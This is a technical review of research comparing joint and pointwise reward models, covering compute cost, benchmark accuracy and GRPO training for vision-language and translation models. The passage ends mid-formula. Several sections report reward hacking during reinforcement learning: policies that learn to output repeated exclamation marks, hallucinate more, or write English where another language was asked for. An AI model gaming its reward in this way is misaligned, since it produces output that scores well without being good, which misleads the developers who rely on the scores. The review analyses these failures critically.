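LinkedIn's system decides which qualifications a member's profile supports. On average, the profile and instructions take up 744 tokens and each qualification takes 28. The model processes about 770 tokens per decision when each qualification is a separate request, but only about 32, or 24 times fewer, when 200 qualifications share one masked pass. Throughput on one GPU rose by an even larger factor, from about 90 decisions per second to about 4,800. *From Generation to Scoring* suggests that large requests may also reduce the work of scheduling and handling outputs.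 The team turned off caching between requests for this test, and caching would have provided some of the gain without the mask. Shuffling and regrouping the qualifications changed at most 0.01% of the decisions, which the paper attributes to rounding.

Two recommendation systems do the same thing. *DuoLM* (2026) implements multi-item scoring on top of SGLang, computing the keys and values for a user's history once per request. *Decision-Native Recommendation with Large Language Models* also blocks attention between candidate items. It attributes efficiency to "sharing the prefix" and consistency across candidate orders mainly to isolating the candidates.

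According to *From Generation to Scoring*, SGLang can run multi-item scoring but vLLM can't. LinkedIn's model produces a yes-or-no probability, where a reward model would use a score head, but it takes that probability from the last token of each item, as Yang and colleagues do with their hidden states. Adapting the method to a pointwise reward model should therefore be fairly simple. SGLang's documentation already lists an interface for reward models, separate from the one for scoring with ordinary language models.

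For videos and images, joint scoring takes about as much computation as the most efficient pointwise implementation. The reason to choose it must then be accuracy, because a developer who only wants speed can get it while scoring each response independently.

### Sharing the prompt during training

The same trick works in training, though it's a little harder because gradients also have to flow back through the prompt. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (Wang and Hegde, 2024) puts a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one into a single sequence and stops the second response from attending to the first. Setting N = 2 in the earlier formula gives the maximum speed-up from processing fewer tokens.

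Training achieved most of the possible speed-up on datasets with long prompts and reasonably long sequences. In one chat dataset, the median prompt was 6.3 times as long as a response, which implies a maximum speed-up of about 1.76 times, and training ran 1.47 times faster. In a summarization dataset, the prompts were 11 times as long, which implies a maximum of about 1.85, but training ran only 1.12 times faster. Its sequences were short, with a median of 416 tokens, so fixed overhead such as reading the network's weights took up more of the time. Packing several examples into each sequence raised the speed-up to 1.35. Across the datasets, speed-ups were between 1.1 and 1.5 times without packing, and mostly between 1.3 and 1.6 times with it.

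Liu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Grouper*, extended the idea to the groups of responses in GRPO. They argue that sharing the prompt gives the same outputs and gradients as repeating it, so it changes only the amount of computation. Both teams trained language models to write answers, but the computation is the same for a network with a score head. Developers could train a pointwise reward model on lists of responses this way, with any of the losses described earlier, and process the same number of tokens as Yang and colleagues' joint model.

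A faster reward model would speed up reinforcement learning as a whole by a smaller factor, since training also spends time on other steps, such as generating the responses. Li and colleagues saw the same effect when they sped up updates to the language model by sharing prompts. On a task with long retrieved documents, the updates ran 6.1 times faster, but the whole process ran only 1.9 times faster.

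### Judges that write their verdicts

Generative judges can be much more expensive, depending on how developers use them. Yang and colleagues ran theirs on every pair of responses and counted wins. Four responses make six pairs, eight make 28 and 16 make 120. Each comparison processes the prompt and two responses, so the total is

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}(P+2R)$$

Comparing every pair of the four responses to the video prompt takes 74,400 tokens, 5.8 times as many as a joint pass. Caching the prompt reduces this to 14,400. Caching helps less when the prompt is short, because each response is still processed in three comparisons. In the short text case, it reduces the total from 6,600 tokens to 6,100, while a joint pass takes 2,100.

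The judge then has to write its verdict, and for each token the GPU has to read all the network's weights from memory. Four billion parameters stored in two bytes each take up 8 gigabytes. An H100 can read roughly 3 terabytes per second, so each token takes at least two or three milliseconds, and an analysis of 500 tokens takes more than a second. A joint pass over the image example, at about 37 trillion FLOPs, would take about a tenth of a second. *You Only Forward Once* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls written analysis "prohibitively slow" for systems that handle many requests, and proposes a model that checks an input against a whole list of requirements in one forward pass.

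Yang and colleagues report that their joint model uses 2 to 17 times fewer FLOPs than open-source baselines on image benchmarks. On video, they describe its FLOP count only as competitive, even though its backbone is smaller than most of the baselines' backbones. The advantage probably shrinks because Molmo2 uses so many tokens for each video. The baseline design that requires the most computation writes a critique of every response before scoring it, which takes two stages per response. They estimated that this design uses 2,937 trillion FLOPs for four responses to a video, though they had to correct for tokens that their measuring tool missed.

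A judge can instead read all four responses at once and name the best with a single letter, without comparing pairs or explaining its choice. It then processes $P+NR$ input tokens and generates one output token, which comes from the same forward pass that reads the input. A judge of the same size would therefore be about as fast as a joint model with a score head. It would give only a winner unless the software also read the probabilities of the other letters. A winner alone is enough for best-of-N selection but not for GRPO.

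Short written lists fall in between. LinkedIn's previous system put 20 qualifications in each prompt and wrote a yes or no for each, in at most 40 output tokens. The masked system that replaced it handled 1.9 times as many decisions per GPU when 99% of requests had to finish within a second, and 1.24 times as many in offline runs with no time limit. In large offline batches, many outputs share each reading of the weights, so writing each one takes less GPU time. The two systems also ran on different engines with different tuning, and the new one was slower offline until engineers reworked it, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of writing out the answers.

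A judge that compares translations in prose before ranking them, as GRRM does, writes far more than 40 tokens, but it also gives reasons for its ranking. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their joint model can't do this.

### Memory and parallel hardware

A joint pass over the video example holds 12,800 tokens in memory. Four separate passes run one after another need only 12,200 at a time, but running them as a parallel batch without sharing the prompt takes 48,800. For long prompts, the joint pass therefore uses less memory than an ordinary batch, and so do the cached and masked versions of separate scoring.

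Training needs more memory, because the network has to keep intermediate results for every token until it has computed the gradients. Li and colleagues reduce the load by computing the prompt once and then training on the responses in small groups, which is possible because the responses never attend to one another. A joint reward model would have to keep the intermediate results for the whole list in memory at once, or recompute some of them.

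Latency also depends on the available hardware. With four GPUs, separate scoring can run all four passes at once and finish in the time of one. For the short text prompt, each GPU then processes 600 tokens, while a joint pass on one GPU processes 2,100. For the video prompt, the figures are 12,200 and 12,800, so separate scoring would finish slightly sooner but use almost four times as much computation. On a single GPU, short passes can leave part of the hardware idle, so a batch of four may take less than four times as long as one. Whether joint scoring is "N times faster" in practice depends on which of these setups a developer would otherwise use.

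### Limits on the length of the list

Yang and colleagues trained with sequences of up to 24,576 tokens. That is enough for 62 responses to the video prompt or 45 to the image prompt, but only three of the 8,000-token mathematics answers. A second answer wouldn't fit at the lengths typical of software-engineering agents. A backbone may accept longer sequences, but the reward model would then be scoring longer lists than any it was trained on.

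If the candidates are masked from one another, splitting a long list doesn't change their scores, and the only extra computation is processing the prompt again. LinkedIn's throughput fell by about 14% when engineers split 200 items into two requests of 100. With joint scoring, splitting the list also changes the scores, and those of the best answers in the two lists might not be comparable. Another pass on those answers would settle which is better, but it would take more computation. Averaging over several orders to reduce position effects would also add computation.

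### When the list changes

Suppose a system has scored four responses and then samples a fifth. A pointwise model can keep the first four scores and score only the new response, which means processing 200 more tokens in the video example if the prompt is still in the cache.

With a causal joint model, the software could also add the fifth response to the end of the sequence and reuse everything before it. However, the earlier scores wouldn't reflect the new response, and the newest candidate would always come last in the sequence. Inserting it earlier, shuffling the list as in training, or removing or replacing a response requires recomputing everything from the first change onward. With a symmetric mask, any change requires rescoring the entire list. If the prompt is cached, this takes little computation when the responses are short. Rescoring all five responses in the video example means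 processing 1,000 tokens, but five mathematics answers would require 40,000.

Joint scoring can also leave hardware idle. The responses in a group usually finish at different times, and a pointwise model can score each one as soon as it's complete. A joint model with a shuffled order can't score the whole list until the slowest response is finished.

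## Accuracy tests of joint against separate scoring

Separate scoring can share the prompt too, so joint scoring has to justify itself through accuracy. Yang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test. They trained a joint reward model and a pointwise one from the same backbone, using a subset of 73,000 samples, and measured both on six benchmarks. The joint model learned from best-of-list cross-entropy and the pointwise model from the Bradley–Terry loss. They repeated the comparison with a second backbone:

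| Benchmark | Molmo2-4B, joint | Molmo2-4B, pointwise | Gap | Qwen3-VL-4B, joint | Qwen3-VL-4B, pointwise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (image pairs) | 62.1% | 57.7% | +4.4 | 63.6% | 67.4% | −3.8 |
| Multimodal RewardBench (image pairs) | 73.8% | 61.9% | +11.9 | 71.2% | 73.5% | −2.3 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward Bench (image pairs) | 88.8% | 64.7% | +24.1 | 84.7% | 88.8% | −4.1 |
| VideoRewardBench (video pairs) | 64.3% | 60.8% | +3.5 | 64.9% | 58.1% | +6.8 |
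| MR²Bench-Image (best of four) | 52.5% | 41.2% | +11.3 | 58.8% | 49.6% | +9.2 |
| MR²Bench-Video (best of four) | 47.1% | 37.6% | +9.5 | 47.5% | 40.6% | +6.9 |
| **Average** | **64.8%** | **54.0%** | **+10.8** | **65.1%** | **63.0%** | **+2.1** |

Guessing would score 50% on the pairs and 25% on the sets of four.

With Molmo2, the joint model is more accurate than the pointwise model on every benchmark. With Qwen3-VL, its average lead falls to about two points. The pointwise Qwen3-VL model is more accurate on all three image-pair benchmarks, but the joint model leads by 6.8 points on video pairs. Yang and colleagues' description of the pointwise model as slightly ahead on pairs therefore holds only for images.

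### The weak Molmo2 baseline

The two joint models have almost the same average, while the two pointwise models differ by nine points. The pointwise Molmo2 model's low score therefore needs more explanation than the joint model's high one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the benefit of attention between responses depends on what the backbone can already do. Another possibility is that the pointwise Molmo2 run went wrong.

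Reward training seems to have made Molmo2 worse at judging answers. The original Molmo2-4B, with no reward training, was also used as a generative judge. It compared answers in pairs, and each answer was scored by its number of wins. This judge averaged 59.7%, 5.7 points higher than the pointwise reward model built from the same model. It had the advantage of seeing two answers together. But for Qwen3-VL-4B, the untrained judge averaged 63.5% and the pointwise reward model 63.0%, so scoring answers separately needn't lower accuracy much.

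The largest gap in the table, 24.1 points, is on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench. The pointwise Qwen3-VL model scored 88.8% there, the same as the joint Molmo2 model, so a pointwise model of this size can do well on that benchmark. Excluding that benchmark lowers Molmo2's average gap from 10.8 points to 8.1.

Both versions used the same training setup, but a learning rate that suits one design may not suit the other, and the team had chosen its score head by testing joint models. Searching over learning rates for the pointwise model and training each design with a few random seeds would show how much of the gap is real. The joint result is better supported, since every joint version of Molmo2 in the team's design tests averaged at least 60.5%.

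### Which data trained the joint Qwen3-VL model?

The Qwen3-VL comparison has a different problem. Yang and colleagues say they ran it on the 73,000-sample subset. Their main results, which follow a description of training on 436,000 samples, also include a joint Qwen3-VL model. Yet the joint model's scores in the two places are identical on five of the six benchmarks and differ by 0.3 points on the sixth, VL-RewardBench (63.6% and 63.3%).

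Two models trained on such different amounts of data would be very unlikely to score so similarly. For Molmo2, training on the full data instead of the subset changed every score and raised the average by 6.4 points. Both sets of Qwen3-VL scores probably come from one model, but the paper doesn't make clear which data it was trained on.

If the joint-scoring model was trained on the subset, the comparison in the table is fair, and joint scoring could do better with this backbone than the main results suggest. If it was trained on the full data while the pointwise model had only the subset, the result is poor for joint scoring, because the model led by only 2.1 points on average and scored lower on three benchmarks despite having about six times as much data.

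### Separating the input from the loss

When a training sample has two responses, the two losses are the same, so the designs differ only in their input. For longer lists, the losses differ too. The joint model treats a list of seven responses as one choice among seven, while a Bradley–Terry model learns from pairs, which could number six (the best response against each of the others) or 21 (every pair). Yang and colleagues don't describe how they made the pairs, which affects how much the longer lists count in training.

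The experiment omits two of the four combinations of input and loss: a pointwise model trained with cross-entropy over the whole list, and a joint model trained with a pairwise loss. The first would be more useful because it would have the same loss as the published joint model and differ only in whether the responses can affect one another's scores.

Replacing cross-entropy with Plackett–Luce changed the joint Molmo2 model's average by one point. This isn't a direct test of how much the loss could explain, because Plackett–Luce contains the cross-entropy term and adds to it, but it makes a ten-point effect from the loss alone look unlikely. A two-point effect is quite plausible, and would account for the whole average gap between joint and separate scoring for Qwen3-VL.

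The most consistent result in the table is on the two benchmarks with sets of four responses, where the joint model scores 6.9 to 11.3 points higher across both backbones. This would be expected if comparing responses helped more when there were more of them. Cross-entropy might also help, because it trains a model to do the same task as these benchmarks, picking the best response from a list.

### The two benchmarks with four answers

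Earlier benchmarks for reward models that handle images and video contain only pairs of answers, so Yang and colleagues built two with longer lists. MR²Bench-Image has 240 prompts with images, based on what people asked a vision-language model on a public test site. A third are ordinary questions about an image, a third concern safety and a third need visual reasoning. Eight models answered each prompt, and annotators ranked the answers. The four-answer version keeps four of these at random, and a reward model is correct if it gives its highest score to the one that annotators ranked highest of the four.

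MR²Bench-Video started with answers from 19 models to 497 questions about 489 videos. 1,116 crowdworkers compared two answers at a time, making about 94,000 judgments. The 19 answers to each question form 171 pairs, so each pair got about one judgment on average.

With so few judgments per pair, some preferences form cycles. To get a ranking, the team treated each preference as an arrow from one answer to another and removed arrows until no cycles remained. This cut the number of arrows by about 22%, from 57,998 to 45,036. For a typical question, the remaining arrows directly connect only about 91 of the 171 pairs of answers. Chains of arrows can determine the order of many other pairs, but if no chain connects two answers, the method can put either one first. The final four-answer version has 495 questions.

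Some of the answers marked correct on the video benchmark must therefore be close to arbitrary, which may be one reason no model in the paper scores above 52.5%. This noise is the same for joint and pointwise models, so it probably makes the gaps between them look smaller than they are, and it can't explain why the joint models score higher.

A more immediate question is whether the benchmarks are large enough to measure the gaps. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

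$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When accuracy is near 50%, its standard error is 3.2 percentage points for the 240 image questions and 2.2 for the 495 video questions. The standard error of the difference between two models is larger, about 4.5 and 3.1 points if their mistakes are independent. It is probably somewhat lower in practice because both models answer the same questions. The four gaps between joint and pointwise models are each two to three times the standard error of the difference, so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain all of them.

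The calculation leaves out chance variation in training, which can matter as much. Changing only the activation function moved the joint Molmo2 model's accuracy on the image benchmark by up to ten points, and the two worst versions barely beat the pointwise model's 41.2%. On the video benchmark, every version beat the pointwise model by at least 3.6 points.

These two benchmarks may deserve more weight than the four with pairs. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a text benchmark with both pairs and longer lists, where a model passes a list only if it prefers the best response to every other one. Accuracy was about 17.5 points lower on lists than on pairs. List accuracy also generally predicted better how well a reward model picked from five sampled responses on outside tests. Zhou and colleagues checked this only for models with a score head and only for selection, not for reinforcement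 learning.

A score near 50% for picking the best of four answers is also better than it looks. The joint Molmo2 model trained on the full data orders 77.4% of the pairs in MR²Bench-Video correctly. If it got each pair right independently with that probability, it would prefer the best answer to all three others only 46% of the time ($0.774^3$), but it does so 50.7% of the time.

Neither benchmark resembles the groups of responses that a reward model scores in GRPO. The image answers come from models as different as GPT-5 and LLaVA-7B, an early open vision-language model, so many of the quality gaps are probably wide. The responses in a GRPO group come from a single model and are usually closer in quality. Jiang and colleagues' argument for side-by-side comparison is strongest for such close responses.

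### Is the joint model the best available?

Yang and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results on six benchmarks for their main model, a joint Molmo2-4B trained on the full 436,000 samples. The claim holds for the average but not for each benchmark. The table compares it with four generative judges, which chose between answers two at a time, and with Skywork-VL-Reward, a pointwise model:

| Benchmark | Joint Molmo2-4B | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B | R1-Reward (7B) | Skywork-VL-Reward (7B) |
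|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 82.2% | 75.0% | 70.5% | 67.1% | 71.4% | 69.0% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.2% | 64.6% | 82.4% | 79.0% | 82.2% | 74.2% |
| MM-RLHF-Reward Bench | 92.4% | 71.8% | 70.6% | 78.8% | 80.6% | 72.4% |
| VideoRewardBench | 66.3% | 68.2% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| MR²Bench-Image | 62.5% | 87.1% | 71.2% | 60.8% | 58.8% | 52.9% |
| MR²Bench-Video | 50.7% | 50.1% | 49.7% | 49.9% | 44.9% | 46.7% |
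| **Average** | **71.2%** | **69.5%** | **67.9%** | **66.9%** | **66.5%** | **63.0%** |

The joint model clearly leads on VL-RewardBench and MM-RLHF-Reward Bench. On Multimodal RewardBench, it ranks seventh, nine points behind R1-Reward, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On MR²Bench-Image, it is almost 25 points behind GPT-5 and behind the open InternVL3-78B, at 65.0%. On MR²Bench-Video, it beats GPT-5 by three questions out of 495, and Gemini 3 Flash, which the team tested separately, scored 52.3%.

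The joint model's lead in the average depends heavily on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench. Without that benchmark, GPT-5 averages 69.0% and the joint model 67.0%. The joint model also had some advantage on that benchmark, because its training data included 16,321 samples from the MM-RLHF dataset, which came out of the same project. It had therefore trained on questions similar to the test questions, though not necessarily on the test questions themselves.

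GPT-5's 87.1% on the image benchmark may be inflated by a bias toward its own answers. GPT-5 generated one of the eight answers to every prompt, so about half the sets of four include its own answer. If people tended to rank GPT-5's answers highly, a bias toward its own style would raise its accuracy as a judge.

The main table also includes some judges tested outside the conditions they were built for. LLaVA-Critic, which was trained only on images, scored 14.7% on VideoRewardBench, where guessing would give 50%. A score that far below chance suggests that it often failed to return a usable verdict, so outscoring it on video provides little evidence about joint scoring.

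The joint Molmo2's results are impressive for a model with 4 billion parameters and a single forward pass. But they don't show that joint scoring was responsible, because none of the other models shares its backbone and training data. The most useful comparison would be with a pointwise Molmo2 trained on all 436,000 samples, which Yang and colleagues don't include in their accuracy results. More data raised the joint model's score on VL-RewardBench from 62.1% to 82.2%, which accounted for about half of its total improvement. A pointwise model might have improved just as much on that benchmark.

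On some benchmarks, much of the joint models' accuracy was already available from their backbones before reward training. Molmo2-4B, used as a generative judge before that training, scored 61.7% on MR²Bench-Image, with two fewer correct answers than the trained joint model. Joint Qwen3-VL-4B did no better than its backbone on three of the six benchmarks, including both that have four responses per question. The joint model also ordered fewer pairs correctly on MR²Bench-Video, 73.8% against the backbone's 75.8%. It still saves computation, because the backbone needed six comparisons to rank four responses.

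Joint Molmo2's rank among open models on MR²Bench-Image also varies by subject. It came first on ordinary visual questions with 56.2%, and no other open model scored above 48.8%. On visual reasoning it scored 55.0%, behind the pointwise IXC-2.5-Reward at 65.0%. Each category has only 80 questions and a standard error of more than five points, so the gap on visual reasoning could easily be chance. But there is no sign that seeing the other answers made the joint model especially good at reasoning.

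### Four answers at once or two at a time

The generative judges in the main table saw each answer alongside another, so none scored pointwise. Yang and colleagues had judges choose directly among four answers, which tests whether seeing more candidates at once helps further.

Joint scoring made little difference to most judges' accuracy. The median change was −1.2 points on images and +0.2 on video. GPT-5 went from 87.1% to 87.5% on images and from 50.1% to 50.5% on video. The large changes on images mostly didn't carry over to video. Qwen3-VL-32B's gain of 6.7 points shrank to 1.0, and InternVL3-78B's loss of 12.9 disappeared, so neither looks like a general effect of longer lists. R1-Reward was the exception, losing 18.8 points on images and 8.9 on video.

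A direct choice takes one call instead of six, so equal accuracy is a good result in practice. The equal accuracy also suggests that, for a capable judge, most of the benefit of comparison comes from seeing just one other answer. This suggestion would be worth testing in a joint reward model with a score head, for example by scoring the same four answers in one list and then in pairs.

### Ranking translations

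Yang, Cheng and colleagues tested joint and separate scoring with generative judges that write numerical scores for translations. They counted how often a judge put two translations of the same sentence in the right order. Five of their six outside test sets use human ratings of translations between Chinese and English or from English into German and Russian. The sixth, Seed-X-Challenge, contains sentences with idioms, slang and specialist terms.

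| Model | Input | Five rated sets | Challenge set | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Separate | 57.2% | 51.3% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Group | 66.4% | 88.9% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Separate | 52.6% | 47.2% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Group | 64.9% | 81.8% | 67.7% |
| Trained generative model (7B) | Separate | 50.6% | 38.4% | 48.6% |
| GRRM (7B) | Group | 62.5% | 73.9% | 64.4% |
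| Bradley–Terry model (7B) | Separate | 62.8% | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| CometKiwi-XXL | Separate | 62.8% | 46.7% | 60.2% |

Giving a generative judge the whole group of translations at once raised its average by 14 to 16 points, a much larger effect than any in the Qwen3-VL comparison. Part of the gain arises because the measure counts a tie as an error unless the human ratings are also tied, and judges that score translations separately often give several of them full marks.

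If a judge gives two translations the same score in 40% of cases and gets 80% of the rest right, its accuracy is 48% when ties count as errors, about the same as guessing. With half a point for each tie, it would score 68%. Ties counted as errors probably explain how the trained generative model could get only 38.4% on the challenge set, where there are two translations and one always counts as better. In GRPO, a tie between two translations does not train the language model to favour either, which is a loss but does less harm than favouring the wrong one.

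The two trained generative models also learned from different labels. GRRM learned from rankings that Gemini produced while reading whole groups, and the separate model learned from scores that Gemini gave to each translation alone. Gemini was 14 points less accurate when it scored translations alone. So the gap between the separate model's 48.6% and GRRM's 64.4% reflects worse training labels as well as the lack of other translations to compare.

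The Bradley–Terry model is a better comparison for GRRM. It starts from the same Qwen2.5-7B backbone, learns from preferences taken from the same group annotations, and outputs real numbers, which almost never tie. On the five rated sets, it averages 62.8%, slightly ahead of GRRM's 62.5%. GRRM leads in the overall average only because of the challenge set, where it is 15 points ahead.

The measure may understate the Bradley–Terry model's performance on the rated sets. The model's scores almost never tie, so it gets nearly every pair with equal human ratings wrong, whereas GRRM can output equal scores.

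This result suggests a way to use comparisons with less compute. The Bradley–Terry model scored each translation alone, but its training labels came from a judge that compared translations side by side. For ordinary text, a pointwise model trained on good comparative labels was as accurate as a model that processed the whole group together and generated a written analysis.

The pointwise model fell short on the challenge set, and the 15-point gap is too large to be luck, since the standard error with 396 sentences is about 2.5 points. But the test is unusual. For each sentence, Yang, Cheng and colleagues sampled four machine translations, kept the one that BLEURT, an automatic metric, rated highest, and paired it with an expert's translation, which they assumed was better. A judge can do well by recognising the serious mistakes that weaker systems make with idioms, and those mistakes are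 much easier to see next to a correct translation. In GRPO, all the candidates may contain the same mistake, so seeing them together may help less.

The team found that randomly chosen translations often had similar human scores, so it required every group to include the highest- and lowest-rated translations of the sentence. This makes the rankings more reliable but leaves fewer of the close comparisons that joint scoring is supposed to help with.

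### Comparison without written reasoning

Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, GRRM reads the translations together and writes an analysis before scoring them. A joint model with a score head also reads them together but cannot write an analysis, so for such a model it matters a great deal which of these two differences helps on the challenge set.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues tested this with COMET-poly and a pairwise judge called MT-Ranker, two existing metrics that use a competing translation but write no analysis. On the challenge set, MT-Ranker scored 65.7% and COMET-poly 66.6%, about halfway between the Bradley–Terry model and GRRM. The team concludes that giving a metric a competing translation helps and that reasoning about that translation helps more.

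That reading is reasonable for the challenge set, but the same two metrics did badly on the five rated sets, where MT-Ranker averaged 54.0% and COMET-poly 51.0%, compared with 62.8% for the two pointwise models. Neither metric was designed to rank a whole group. The team had to build MT-Ranker's rankings from pairwise results using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. For COMET-poly, the team paired each translation with another chosen at random, so two translations in the same group could be scored against different ones.

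The metrics also differ from GRRM in backbone and training data, so the effects of comparison and reasoning can't be cleanly separated. A direct test would be to build a joint model with a score head from Qwen2.5-7B and train it on the same Gemini rankings. The written analysis would be unnecessary if this model matched GRRM on the challenge set. If it only matched the Bradley–Terry model, then reading the candidates together would not help without the analysis.

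### Choosing from a larger set of samples

Niu and colleagues tested their Ranking Reward Model by the quality of the answers it selected. On mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote several solutions, and the team chose among them by combining a majority vote with either the ranking model or Skywork-Reward-V2, a pointwise model. The ranking model did as well or better, and its advantage grew with the number of solutions. On writing tasks, Niu and colleagues report that the ranking model consistently picked better texts when each model chose from eight samples.

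Both results favour reading answers together, but the two reward models also differ in their base models and training data. Skywork-Reward-V2 is built on Llama 3.1, while the ranking model for mathematics is built on Qwen2.5-7B and was trained on 25,000 examples in which correct answers always ranked above incorrect ones. A pointwise model trained on the same examples would also have learned to favour correct solutions, and might have been as accurate as the ranking model.

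The growing advantage isn't clear evidence that longer lists help, either. The ranking model reads only four solutions at a time, so the test with 16 solutions measures repeated choices among four, not a joint reading of all 16.

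## Reinforcement learning and answer selection with joint scores

Yang and colleagues also used their joint reward model in GRPO, which compares each score only with the rest of its group. They trained Molmo2-4B, the vision-language model that their main reward model is also built on, for 500 steps on 50,000 open-ended prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and the reward model scored them together. In a second set of runs, a pointwise model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss supplied the rewards.

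GPT-4 then judged the trained models on three benchmarks of open-ended answers about images:

| Benchmark | Before GRPO | Joint rewards | Pointwise rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision (win rate) | 54.6% | 60.2% | 55.8% |
| LLaVA-Bench (overall score) | 92.4 | 97.0 | 91.6 |
| MMHal (score from 0 to 6) | 3.98 | 4.25 | 4.17 |

Joint rewards raised scores by 5.6 points on WildVision and 4.6 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with a gain of 1.2 and a loss of 0.8 when each response was scored alone. The two methods were close on MMHal, which tests for invented details. The team reports that the model trained with joint rewards also kept its performance on 24 standard benchmarks with short or multiple-choice answers, while the other model declined on several. The team also reports small gains on video, but the larger one, 1.8 points on EgoSchema, amounts to nine of 500 questions.

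### Five runs with different settings

The pointwise column shows the best of four runs. Two of the others ended in reward hacking, where a model learns to write answers that score well without being good. The settings matter here, especially the KL coefficient, which sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

| Reward model | Weights trained | Learning rate | KL coefficient | Result |
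|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | All except the vision part | 0.00001 | 0.05 | WildVision 60.2% |
| Pointwise | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | WildVision 55.8% |
| Pointwise | LoRA, rank 64 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Repeated exclamation marks for every input |
| Pointwise | Full fine-tuning | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1% |
| Pointwise | Full fine-tuning | 0.000001 | 0.5 | WildVision 53.4%, hallucination rate 38.5% |

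Yang and colleagues describe the comparison as using the same setup, but no pointwise run shared the joint run's learning rate or KL coefficient. Both pointwise runs that ended in reward hacking had a KL coefficient less than half as large as the joint run's, so their policies were freer to drift. The remaining pointwise run had a KL coefficient ten times as large as the joint run's and a tenth of its learning rate, so its policy may have changed too little to improve. However, the joint run's higher learning rate should have put it at a disadvantage by making hacking more likely. A pointwise run with exactly the joint run's settings would make the comparison fairer.

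The claim that joint rewards avoid the instability "entirely" also rests on a single run. If half the joint runs failed, as half the pointwise runs did, a single run would still have a 50% chance of succeeding.

The two reward models may also have differed a lot in accuracy. The team doesn't state how much data the pointwise model in this experiment was trained on. If it was the one from the accuracy tests, it was about 17 points less accurate on average than the joint model trained on the full data. A reward model that much more accurate would probably train a better language model, whether it saw one response at a time or several.

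### What comparison could add to GRPO

Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to a "comparative reward signal", in contrast to the "independent absolute scores" of a pointwise model. But GRPO already turns absolute scores into relative ones when it computes the advantages, so joint scoring can change only the order of the four answers and the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

The explanation therefore depends on accuracy on the model's own samples. A researcher could measure this accuracy by having people rank some of the groups produced during training, but Yang and colleagues don't report such a test.

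Joint scoring might also make some kinds of reward hacking harder. If a policy produced one answer made of exclamation marks and three normal answers, a joint reward model would only have to rank the first below the others, while a pointwise model would have to recognise it as bad with nothing to compare it to. This protection would disappear once all four answers were exclamation marks, because the joint model would still rank one of them first.

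Yang and colleagues offer a plot of the average reward on validation prompts as further evidence of stability. The reward rose steadily with the joint model, but a joint model's average score can rise even if the answers don't improve. The pointwise curve, which the paper calls flat in one place and unstable in another, is easier to interpret because a pointwise model's scores stay comparable throughout a run. Reward hacking usually makes the reward climb while quality falls. If the curve is flat and comes from the best pointwise run, it suggests that the language model barely improved even as measured by the reward model, which looks more like too little training than unstable rewards.

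A clearer test of progress would be to add one of the starting model's answers to each validation list and count how often the newer answers score higher than it.

### Training a translation model

Yang, Cheng and colleagues compared more kinds of reward, and with a common starting point. They first taught a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reason about translations and write them, then trained it with GRPO on about 150,000 examples in ten languages. Only the reward changed between the runs below. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the results out of 100 with a human translation for reference:

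| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages | Challenge set, Chinese to English | Challenge set, English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 | 80.8 | 74.3 |
| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 81.9 |
| CometKiwi | 88.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
| Bradley–Terry model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| Pointwise generative model | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 | 84.3 | 46.4 |
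| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 84.4 |

GRRM, which reads the whole group and writes out a comparison, did best in every column. (The paper gives exactly the same figure, 83.86, for its result on the seven languages under a different judge, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

The low scores of the Bradley–Terry and pointwise generative models come from reward hacking, in which the translation model learned to write English when the task called for another language. This can't happen when the target is English, and there GRRM leads the Bradley–Terry model by only 1.0 point on ordinary text and 1.7 on the challenge set.

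Benchmark accuracy would not have predicted this collapse. In the ranking tests, the Bradley–Terry model was about as accurate as GRRM on ordinary translations. But those tests compared the outputs of translation systems, which are presumably rarely in the wrong language. Reinforcement learning leads the model being trained to make the kinds of error that the reward model has seldom seen.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues argue that pointwise rewards do not reliably distinguish a failure to follow instructions from a poor translation. CometKiwi is a counterexample, because it scores each translation alone, without a human reference, and still improved the results in every column. The pointwise generative model also learned from poorer labels than GRRM did, so pointwise scoring may not be the reason it did worse.

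The Bradley–Terry model's result is harder to attribute to training data, since it learned from the same group annotations as GRRM. Seeing the group may well have helped GRRM. When one translation out of four is in English and the rest are in German, the mistake is easy to spot, so GRRM could have penalised it before it spread. But GRRM also writes an analysis, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Adding a simple language check to the pointwise rewards would show how much of GRRM's lead remains without this fault.

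The trained translator did well against much larger systems. With DeepSeek-R1 as judge, its best version scored 88.6 on the Chinese-to-English challenge set, compared with 88.0 for DeepSeek-R1's own translations, and 83.3 on the English-to-Chinese set, compared with 84.4. GRRM worked better when the translator reasoned before answering. With gpt-oss-120b as judge, the translator scored 84.4 on the English-to-Chinese challenge set with reasoning and 79.4 without it.

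### Turning ranks into rewards

A model that outputs only a ranking needs a rule for turning ranks into numbers. Niu and colleagues propose two in a framework called Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR). Let $k_i$ be the rank of answer $i$, with 1 for the best and $M$ for the worst. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as essay writing, the reward is

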